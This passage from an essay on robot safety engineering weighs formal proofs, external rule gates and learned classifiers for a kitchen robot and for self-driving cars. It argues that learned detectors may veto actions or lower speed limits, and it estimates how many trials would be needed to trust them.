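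The variation in the new colour model comes from a few physical conditions, such as lighting, so engineers can tell which conditions a proof covers. But Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the model to the camera it replaces, and they trained and tested it on simulated pictures. For the colour version, they also replaced the benchmark's distance network with a smaller one of a type that is easier to verify. In about 10 GPU-hours, their method verified 120 cells with the small network and 10 with the original. The small network is less accurate, with an average error of 38 centimetres compared with 17 for the original.

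A proof would be much harder for a kitchen. The braking problem has two state variables and one fixed obstacle, while a model of the kitchen would have to cover a moving child, sloshing water and everything that can hide a person from the camera. A proof might still be feasible for a narrow part of the robot, such as a small network that slows the arm as it nears a flat surface.

### Whether the evidence can replace an external gate

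Some engineers would keep a separate gate however good this evidence is, because the learned model could still fail in a situation that no test covered. Kim, Chen and colleagues argued that, for robots, something outside the model has to be able to stop the action when this happens. None of the methods above rules out such failures, since tests cover only the hazards that someone staged, calibration covers only hazards like the recorded ones, and proofs cover only a model of the camera. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still lists safety assurance while the car is driving as an open problem.

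An external gate usually depends on learned perception too. Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to catch danger in a wide range of conditions. They argue that an ordinary monitor for a self-driving car can't meet all three goals, because avoiding both false alarms and misses requires sophisticated perception, which nobody can yet verify. A monitor with crude perception will either brake for snowflakes or overlook a motorcycle.

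I find this reply convincing as a criticism of treating the rule gate as proven, but not as a reason to remove it. An external gate with its own camera and detector can catch some of the policy's mistakes even if it makes others, and engineers can change its rules without retraining anything. But the reply does show that the miss rates of the gate's detectors need to be measured, just as they would be for a classifier that judges embeddings directly, because a rule that blocks hot kettles near children allows them whenever the detector misses a child.

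### What the kitchen robot should accept

The robot should let a spill classifier and a detector for unfamiliar scenes veto actions, with both working directly from the camera embedding. They might catch the hanging cord, which the rules can't represent, and because they can only veto, they can't approve anything the rules forbid. Engineers mainly need to measure false alarms and limit retries. Once the robot is holding hot water, a veto should trigger the tested backup instead of freezing the arm.

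A low risk score should not be enough to permit an action. Suppose the rules forbid carrying a kettle past the child unless it is cold, and the classifier's score suggests that it is. If the designers want the classifier to mistake fewer than one in 10,000 boiling kettles for a cold one, they need 30,000 varied trials without a miss, repeated after each new encoder. A signed reading from a thermometer in the water is much easier to check. Depth readings can similarly confirm that a path is empty. The robot can't avoid relying on the child detector when it plans a route around the child, so that detector needs the largest test, with separate results for children who are half hidden, and preferably a second sensor that fails for different reasons.

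For speed, the robot can accept a learned input that only lowers the limit:

```
speed limit = min(limit from the rules, limit from the classifier)
```

The argument for accepting a learned veto also applies to a classifier that lowers the speed limit, and slowing down is usually less disruptive than stopping. However, the classifier shouldn't be able to slow a backup movement away from the child. Raising the limit gives the robot permission to move faster. With the penalty of 1,000 used earlier for carrying a boiling kettle fast, a heat detector must be wrong less than about 0.1% of the time before the robot should speed up on a "cold" reading. Showing this would take about 3,000 tests on boiling kettles without a mistake. At five minutes per kettle, that is 250 hours of testing, which would probably cost more than adding a thermometer.
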